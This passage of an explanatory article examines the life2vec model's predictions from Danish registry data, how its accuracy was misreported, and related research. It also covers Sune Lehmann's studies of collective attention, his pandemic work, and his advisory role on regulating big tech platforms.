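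After each batch of guesses, the program adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the errors. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar lists of numbers. The nearest neighbours of "travel attendant" include "travel consultant" and "aviation", and the token for a wrist fracture is close to the one for a forearm fracture. The income levels started as 100 arbitrary labels, and the model arranged them in order from lowest to highest. To check whether these patterns arose by chance, the team trained three copies of the model on different people from different random starting points. The distances between tokens in any two copies had a correlation of about 0.66.

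In the second stage, finetuning, the team fits the model to one outcome, such as death within four years. A new final part combines all the lists in Karen's life into a summary of 280 numbers by taking a weighted average, then turns that summary into a score between 0 and 1. The program compares the scores of people in the training data with what happened to them and adjusts the model again. Karen would get a different summary for a different outcome, such as emigration.

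### Predicting death

The team used records from 2008 to 2015 for 3.25 million people aged 25 to 70. It included only people with at least 12 records of income, such as salary or pension, in 2015, which excluded those with little or no registered income. For the mortality test, the team kept only the 2.3 million people aged 35 to 65, because few of them die and age alone is a poor guide to who will. It measured performance on 100,000 people left out of training.

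When deaths are rare, a model can be right nearly all the time by predicting that everyone survives. The Matthews correlation coefficient avoids this problem:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of deaths the model correctly predicted, and FN is the number it missed. TN is the number of survivors it correctly identified, and FP is the number it wrongly predicted would die. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. The team used a version corrected for people whose fate is unknown, for example because they emigrated.

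| Method | Information used | Corrected MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life table | age and sex | 0.06 | 55.5% |
| Logistic regression | how often each token occurs | 0.15 | 63.9% |
| Simple neural network | how often each token occurs | 0.34 | 76.8% |
| Recurrent network | full sequence | 0.37 | 77.8% |
| life2vec | full sequence | 0.41 | 78.8% |

Savcisens and colleagues report that life2vec beat the other methods by 11%. That figure is its lead over the recurrent network, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time. The lead is modest, and a simple neural network that ignored the order of events already scored 0.34, so the rich data explain more of the success than the transformer does. Life2vec's own score fell to 0.32 when the team removed all health records, and was 0.38 when the team kept those records but removed details such as job type and industry.

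High income and managerial jobs moved predictions towards survival, while being male or having a psychiatric diagnosis moved them towards death. These are correlations, so they do not show that a promotion would lengthen anyone's life. The model correctly predicted a larger share of deaths in 2016 than in 2019. It also performed very differently for people born in Denmark than for people born abroad, possibly because the data contain far fewer immigrants.

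### Where "78% accuracy" came from

Life2vec only sorts people into those likely and unlikely to die within four years, but many newspapers and websites misreported this. International Business Times UK's *New AI Model Predicts Potential Lifespan And It Is Eerily Accurate* said that life2vec could determine a person's life expectancy with 78% accuracy, and SiliconANGLE (2023) wrote that it could predict the time of death.

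The team gave deaths and survivals equal weight when calculating the 78.8% in the table, so random guessing would score 50%. In an online Q&A, Lehmann's group, the Social Complexity Lab (2023), explained that more than 95% of people in this age range survive the four years, so without the weighting, always predicting survival would be over 95% accurate.

When a model with a balanced accuracy of 78.8% predicts that a person will die, it can still be wrong most of the time. In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 people die. The model correctly predicts 32 of the deaths (80%) and 744 of the 960 survivals (77.5%), which gives a balanced accuracy of 78.8%. But it also predicts death for 216 people who survive, so only 13% of its predictions of death are correct.

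Michael Ludkovski, a statistician who works on insurance risk, said in Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* that he found the results hard to interpret because actuaries estimate a risk instead of sorting people into dead and alive. life2vec does produce a score between 0 and 1, but the team trained it on roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivals, so one survivor's score of 0.23 does not mean a 23% chance of dying.

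Lehmann told Communications of the ACM that he chose to predict death to catch people's attention, and might have picked something like income if he had known how far the story would spread.

### Personality and emigration

The team also tested whether life2vec could predict extraversion, which no registry records. Zettler and Lilleholt had questionnaires in which 9,794 people responded to ten statements about extraversion on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's predictions of these responses scored no higher than about 0.25 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

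life2vec scored higher than the recurrent network on most statements, but the difference was statistically significant for only four of the ten, including "I sometimes feel that I am a worthless person". For a statement about making friends in a new place, the recurrent network did better than chance and life2vec did not. In a further test, on emigration, life2vec had a corrected MCC of 0.17 against 0.14 for the recurrent network.

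Savcisens and colleagues argue that life2vec is valuable for more than prediction. A recurrent network's embeddings are organized around one outcome, while life2vec's pretrained embeddings can be used for many and are worth studying in themselves. In 2025 Lehmann still felt that "nobody understood what was great about the paper", and he spent much of his talk explaining embeddings. The variety of tests supports his view that the model is general, though its weak results in predicting personality suggest that its accuracy depends heavily on the outcome.

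### Does life2vec contradict the 160-team study?

Savcisens and colleagues contrast their results with *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, a 2020 study by the Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik and others. In it, 160 teams tried to predict the same outcomes from the same data. According to Princeton University's *The Book of Life*, Salganik took inspiration from contests such as the Netflix Prize, in which competitors predicted film ratings that the organisers had held back.

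The teams had survey data on a few thousand American families and predicted six outcomes, including a teenager's school grades and whether the family faced eviction. Even the best entries did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. Salganik and his co-authors concluded that there may be practical limits to predicting lives. Savcisens and colleagues reply that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible" with detailed enough data.

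The two results conflict less than this suggests. life2vec had data on hundreds of times more people, including their hospital diagnoses, and serious illness often comes before death. A survey is unlikely to contain as good a warning of an eviction. life2vec also did poorly on the personality test, which is closer to the problem the 160 teams faced because it had under 10,000 questionnaires and a target that is hard to measure. To settle the matter, researchers would have to predict the same outcomes with both kinds of data. Salganik called life2vec exciting in Scientific American, but said it was hard to determine how well it does relative to reality.

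### Writing lives in ordinary language

Salganik has since worked on an alternative. *The Book of Life approach* (Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, turns registry data into plain text instead of special tokens. The team created more than 100 million "books of life", each about three pages long, for 4 million people in the Netherlands.

life2vec had to learn from scratch that a travel attendant has something to do with aviation, whereas a large language model already has such knowledge from its training on ordinary text. Plain text also makes it easier to include other people, such as the history of someone's partner, which life2vec leaves out. Verhagen and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and acknowledge that there is still little evidence of how well it predicts.

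In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for using plain text. They finetuned an existing language model on about 65,000 people from a long-running German survey, a fiftieth of the number in life2vec's data. Given part of a person's life, LifeSentence correctly predicted both the next event and the age at which it happened in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional method and 8.8% for a transformer trained only on the survey. The transformer's low score supports the idea that a model like life2vec needs data on millions of people, but Liu and colleagues did not test life2vec itself.

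LifeSentence also reproduced known patterns such as the gender pay gap. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the sequences of events alone, but that is hard to establish because the language model's original training data probably included descriptions of the pay gap.

Other researchers have returned to social networks. *Embeddings of Nation-Level Social Networks* (2026) applies embeddings to the population network of the Netherlands, whose five layers include family and household ties, and uses the results for prediction. This is close to Lassen and Lehmann's 2020 question of how much a person's connections reveal about the course of their life.

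## What has he said and done in public about platforms and prediction?

In the mid-2010s, well before life2vec, Lehmann noticed he was finding it harder to concentrate. He told Krull that this gave him the idea for a study of public attention. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019), with Lehmann as the last of four authors, measured how fast popular topics rise and fade.

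### Popular topics fade sooner

The team assumed that every time someone uses a hashtag, buys a cinema ticket or searches for a name, that topic gets a small share of the public's attention. They gathered seven kinds of data.

| Source | What the team counted | Period | Faster rise and fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | uses of each hashtag | 2013–2016 | yes |
| Google Books | uses of each phrase, per book | about 100 years | yes |
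| Cinema | US ticket sales for each Hollywood film, per cinema | about 40 years | yes |
| Google | searches for each topic | 2010–2018 | yes |
| Reddit | comments on each post | 2010–2015 | yes |
| Physics papers | citations of each paper | about 25 years | barely |
| Wikipedia | visits to each article | 2012–2017 | barely |

For Twitter, they took the 50 most used hashtags in every hour from a collection of about 43 billion tweets, which gives 438,000 places a year. In 2013, 25,031 different hashtags shared those places, an average of 17.5 hours each in the top 50. In 2016, there were 36,703 hashtags, and the average fell to 11.9 hours. A hashtag could collect its hours in several separate spells, so these averages do not measure the length of a single burst of popularity.

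To compare tweets with cinema tickets, the team used relative gains:

gain = [L(t) − L(t − 1)] / L(t − 1)

Here L(t) is a topic's popularity on day t, or in week or year t where the data were coarser. A hashtag with 1,000 uses on Monday and 3,000 on Tuesday has a gain of 2. The team measured losses the same way, going backwards in time. Over the years both gains and losses grew while the peaks stayed about as high, so topics were reaching similar popularity sooner and then losing it sooner.

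Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia and scientific citations hardly changed because people use them more for knowledge than to follow what is popular. On Twitter, the acceleration was weaker for hashtags lower in the ranking. The result therefore applies mainly to the most popular topics.

### A model of competing topics

To explain the pattern, the team adapted equations that biologists use for species competing for the same food. In this version the species are topics and the food is attention:

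dLᵢ/dt = r_p × Lᵢ × [1 − (r_c/K) × Yᵢ − c × Σ Lⱼ]

The left side is the speed at which topic i gains or loses popularity. People imitate each other, so a popular topic attracts new content at the rate r_p. Yᵢ is the amount of earlier content about the topic, with older content counting for less. People consume this content at the rate r_c and get bored. The last term adds up the popularity of all the other topics, and c sets how strongly they compete. K limits how far a topic can grow.

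For a single topic with no competitors and an audience that never forgets, the equation has an exact solution, in which the peak height is K × r_p / (2 × r_c). If people produce and consume content twice as fast, the height stays the same but the topic rises and falls in half the time, which is the pattern in the data.

The researchers then simulated 300 competing topics and fitted the model to the gains on Twitter in 2016. By changing only the communication rate, with r_p and r_c kept equal, they also reproduced the earlier years. Changing the other settings didn't reproduce them. A shorter public memory, for example, made the peaks higher, and more topics made both the peaks and the slopes smaller. The number of tweets a week with a top-50 hashtag had in fact risen from two million in late 2013 to four million at the end of 2016.

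The model fits well with only one number changing, which is good evidence that a faster flow of content could cause the acceleration. The good fit doesn't rule out other causes, such as changes in how Twitter promoted hashtags. The model's rates are also hard to check directly, because they describe growth per piece of content, while the team could only measure the total.

None of this measures anyone's attention span. The researchers distinguish collective attention from the attention psychologists study, which is how one person's mind selects what to focus on. If everybody posts and reads faster, the public will tire of each topic sooner even if nobody concentrates any worse. Krull's summary, that our collective attention is decreasing, is therefore misleading. The model assumes the public has a limited amount of attention and moves it between topics more often.

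Lehmann has also spoken about the attention of individuals. "There's nothing wrong with the smartphone as such," he told Krull in 2024. He blames social media apps, saying their makers design them to take as much of people's time and attention as possible, and he thinks email can do similar damage. The calendar is the only app he allows to make a sound on his phone. The 2019 study fits this view only loosely, because it has no data on how apps affect concentration. Its figures for books also go back about a century, so social media can't be the whole explanation for the acceleration.

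### Work on the pandemic

When COVID-19 reached Denmark in 2020, the government needed to know how people meet, which Lehmann had studied using DTU's smartphones. According to his DTU page, he served on the government's task force to model the spread of the disease.

Lehmann was also one of five experts on the advisory board for Smittestop, the Danish contact-tracing app. According to Macaraig (2020), in *Denmark launches coronavirus app Smittestop*, the app came out on 18 June 2020 and notified users who had been within a metre of an infected person for more than 15 minutes. In *Faktaark smittestop*, the Danish Ministry of the Interior and Health describes the board's job as advising on data security, the choice of technology and the protection of privacy.

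Like the DTU study, the app detected nearby phones by Bluetooth, but it used technology from Google and Apple. Its early uptake was about 12% of the population, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory for innovation in the public sector. As with the records of a single phone company, both people had to be users. If users had been spread evenly across the country, the app could have detected only about 1.4% of meetings (0.12 × 0.12). The real share was probably higher, since friends and families tend to make similar choices, but it would still have been small.

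Lehmann's other pandemic work was for HOPE, short for How Democracies Cope with Covid19. Michael Bang Petersen, a political scientist at Aarhus University, led the project, and Lehmann was one of three co-leaders, with Andreas Roepstorff of Aarhus and Rebecca Adler-Nissen of the University of Copenhagen. The Carlsberg Foundation announced a grant of DKK 25 million, but its grant record, *HOPE*, lists the full amount as about DKK 30.3 million.

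HOPE ran from 2020 to 2023. Its researchers combined epidemic figures with surveys, ethnographic studies, social media posts and other digital traces from several countries, as Aarhus BSS's *New research to explore consequences of coronavirus* describes. Krull credits the team with working out from people's behaviour how different lockdown measures would affect the spread of infection. In the project's work on platforms, according to SODAS's *HOPE*, researchers compared how true and false information spread, and studied Danish tweets that had disappeared from Twitter to find out what gets deleted and why.

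### Advising on the technology giants

In June 2022 the Danish government set up an expert group on the technology giants, and in August SODAS (2022) announced that Lehmann and Adler-Nissen were members. Mikkel Flyverbom, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, chaired the group. It published its first report, *Democratic Control over Big Tech Business Models* (2023), in July 2023.

The report traces many problems to the way these companies earn money. They collect data on what people do, use it to predict and influence what people will do next, and sell advertisers access to the right users. The longer people stay, the more data and advertising revenue the companies get. The group made 13 recommendations, and these would change the most for users:

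- Companies would have to let people use their services without collecting data to profile or track them.
- Autoplay, notifications and feeds chosen by an algorithm would be off until the user turned them on.
- A "neutrality button" would erase what the platform had learned about a user's preferences and show posts in order of time.
- The EU would ban targeted advertising based on profiles of personal data for everyone. It already had such a ban for minors.
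- Children would need a parent's consent to the use of their data until they were 16, instead of 13, and platforms would have to check users' ages properly.

The group also wanted companies to assess the effects of their algorithms before launching them and to give researchers more access to data. Most of these changes need EU action because EU law already covers much of the field.

The group acknowledged that research on social media and well-being is inconclusive, as is research on political polarisation, but argued for precaution until more is known. Precaution is easier to defend for a default setting that users can change than for a ban on a whole kind of advertising, although the case for the ban also rests on privacy.

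The government decided to follow the recommendations, according to the Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *Ekspertgruppens AI-anbefalinger* (2024). In an answer to Folketinget, the Danish parliament, a minister wrote that the government had raised the age of consent to data processing on the group's advice, but to 15 instead of the 16 it had recommended. On 29 February 2024 the group presented another 13 recommendations, on how the technology giants develop and use AI. In December 2024 Flyverbom launched a further report with three ministers, according to CBS, his business school.

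The recommendations are joint, so they don't show what Lehmann himself proposed. But the members fully agreed that regulation and enforcement had to become much faster, and the proposals on autoplay and notifications are close to what he told Krull about apps.

### The life2vec team's safeguards

Lehmann was helping to write advice to the government on limiting predictions about people's lives while his group was finishing life2vec, a model that makes such predictions. The journal received the life2vec paper on 6 June 2023, and the government received the advice the same month.

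When the paper came out that December, DTU announced it in *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives* (Brixen, 2023). Lehmann said there that technology companies already use similar methods to profile people on social networks, predict their behaviour and influence them. He wanted a democratic debate about where the technology is going and whether "this is a development we want".

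His two positions are compatible if what matters is who makes the predictions and why. The expert group wanted to stop companies from using profiles to sell advertising. Savcisens and colleagues describe life2vec as a research prototype that isn't meant for any real-world task. The records have no names or addresses, and they stay at Statistics Denmark, which logs all use of them. Its rules forbid using a model like life2vec to profile people, make automated decisions about them or extract personal data it may have memorised. Researchers may publish overall statistics from the model's predictions, and these may inform policy. Before any authority uses the model itself for policy, Savcisens and colleagues want an audit of whether it treats different groups fairly and whether people can understand its predictions. They expected the EU's AI Act to make such audits compulsory.

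Private companies can also access Statistics Denmark's data, but only for scientific purposes. An insurer that used life2vec to set a customer's premium would break the rules. However, the rules cover only this model and these data, so they can't stop an insurer in another country from training a similar model on its own records.

Did publishing the paper make that more likely? Lehmann's points that companies already do this kind of thing and that life2vec combines existing methods partly answer the question. A company with good engineers learned little from the paper about how to build such a model, but it might have learned that the approach works on income and hospital records, which are more sensitive than most of what people do on social media.

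### Consent and bias

Unlike the students in the DTU phone study, the millions of people in the Danish registries never gave their consent. Because the research is scientific, it is partly exempt from the EU's data protection law, including the right to have one's data erased. This makes scientific sense, because a registry that people could leave would soon stop covering the whole population, and those who left would probably differ from those who stayed. But it means people depend entirely on Statistics Denmark and the researchers to protect them.

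Savcisens and colleagues point out that even these data lack information on people who have no salary or who avoid the health service. Besides its uneven results for immigrants, life2vec predicted deaths better for women than for men, and for younger people than for older ones. If a health service used the model to decide whom to invite for a check-up, it would more often overlook people in the groups where the model does worse.

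The ban on using life2vec for decisions about individuals applies to the current model, and the researchers don't rule out such uses later. The paper's abstract mentions "possibilities for personalized interventions", and Brixen reports that privacy and bias problems need more study before anyone uses the model to assess a person's risk of disease. Lehmann wanted the public to debate, among other questions, whether a later version should help doctors.

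### The death calculator and the map

Careless journalists were only partly to blame for the picture of life2vec as a death calculator. The paper's introduction lists "time of death" as one of the two things the model predicts, and DTU said in its announcement that such models could "even estimate the time of death". DTU also promised high accuracy for personality, where the results were weak. Lehmann's group was more careful in its online Q&A, but DTU had already given newspapers the dramatic version.

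In his August 2025 talk, Lehmann called it a "tragedy" that nobody had understood the paper. He most values its embeddings, which place life events on a kind of map, and he presented them as a model of the world. In one example from the paper, the official classification of diseases puts the hospital code for patients with heart implants in a different chapter from heart disease, but life2vec placed it next to heart failure and other heart conditions, because the same people tend to have both.

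The map also changes how researchers work. In a traditional study of mortality, they first choose the variables that might matter, such as age, illness and income. Lehmann said that with life2vec they can "just throw all of your information in there". That is a slight exaggeration, since his team still had to choose which registries to use and how to group thousands of diagnoses.

He also suggested searching the map for associations and biases, though these too would be correlations that researchers would have to explain by other means.
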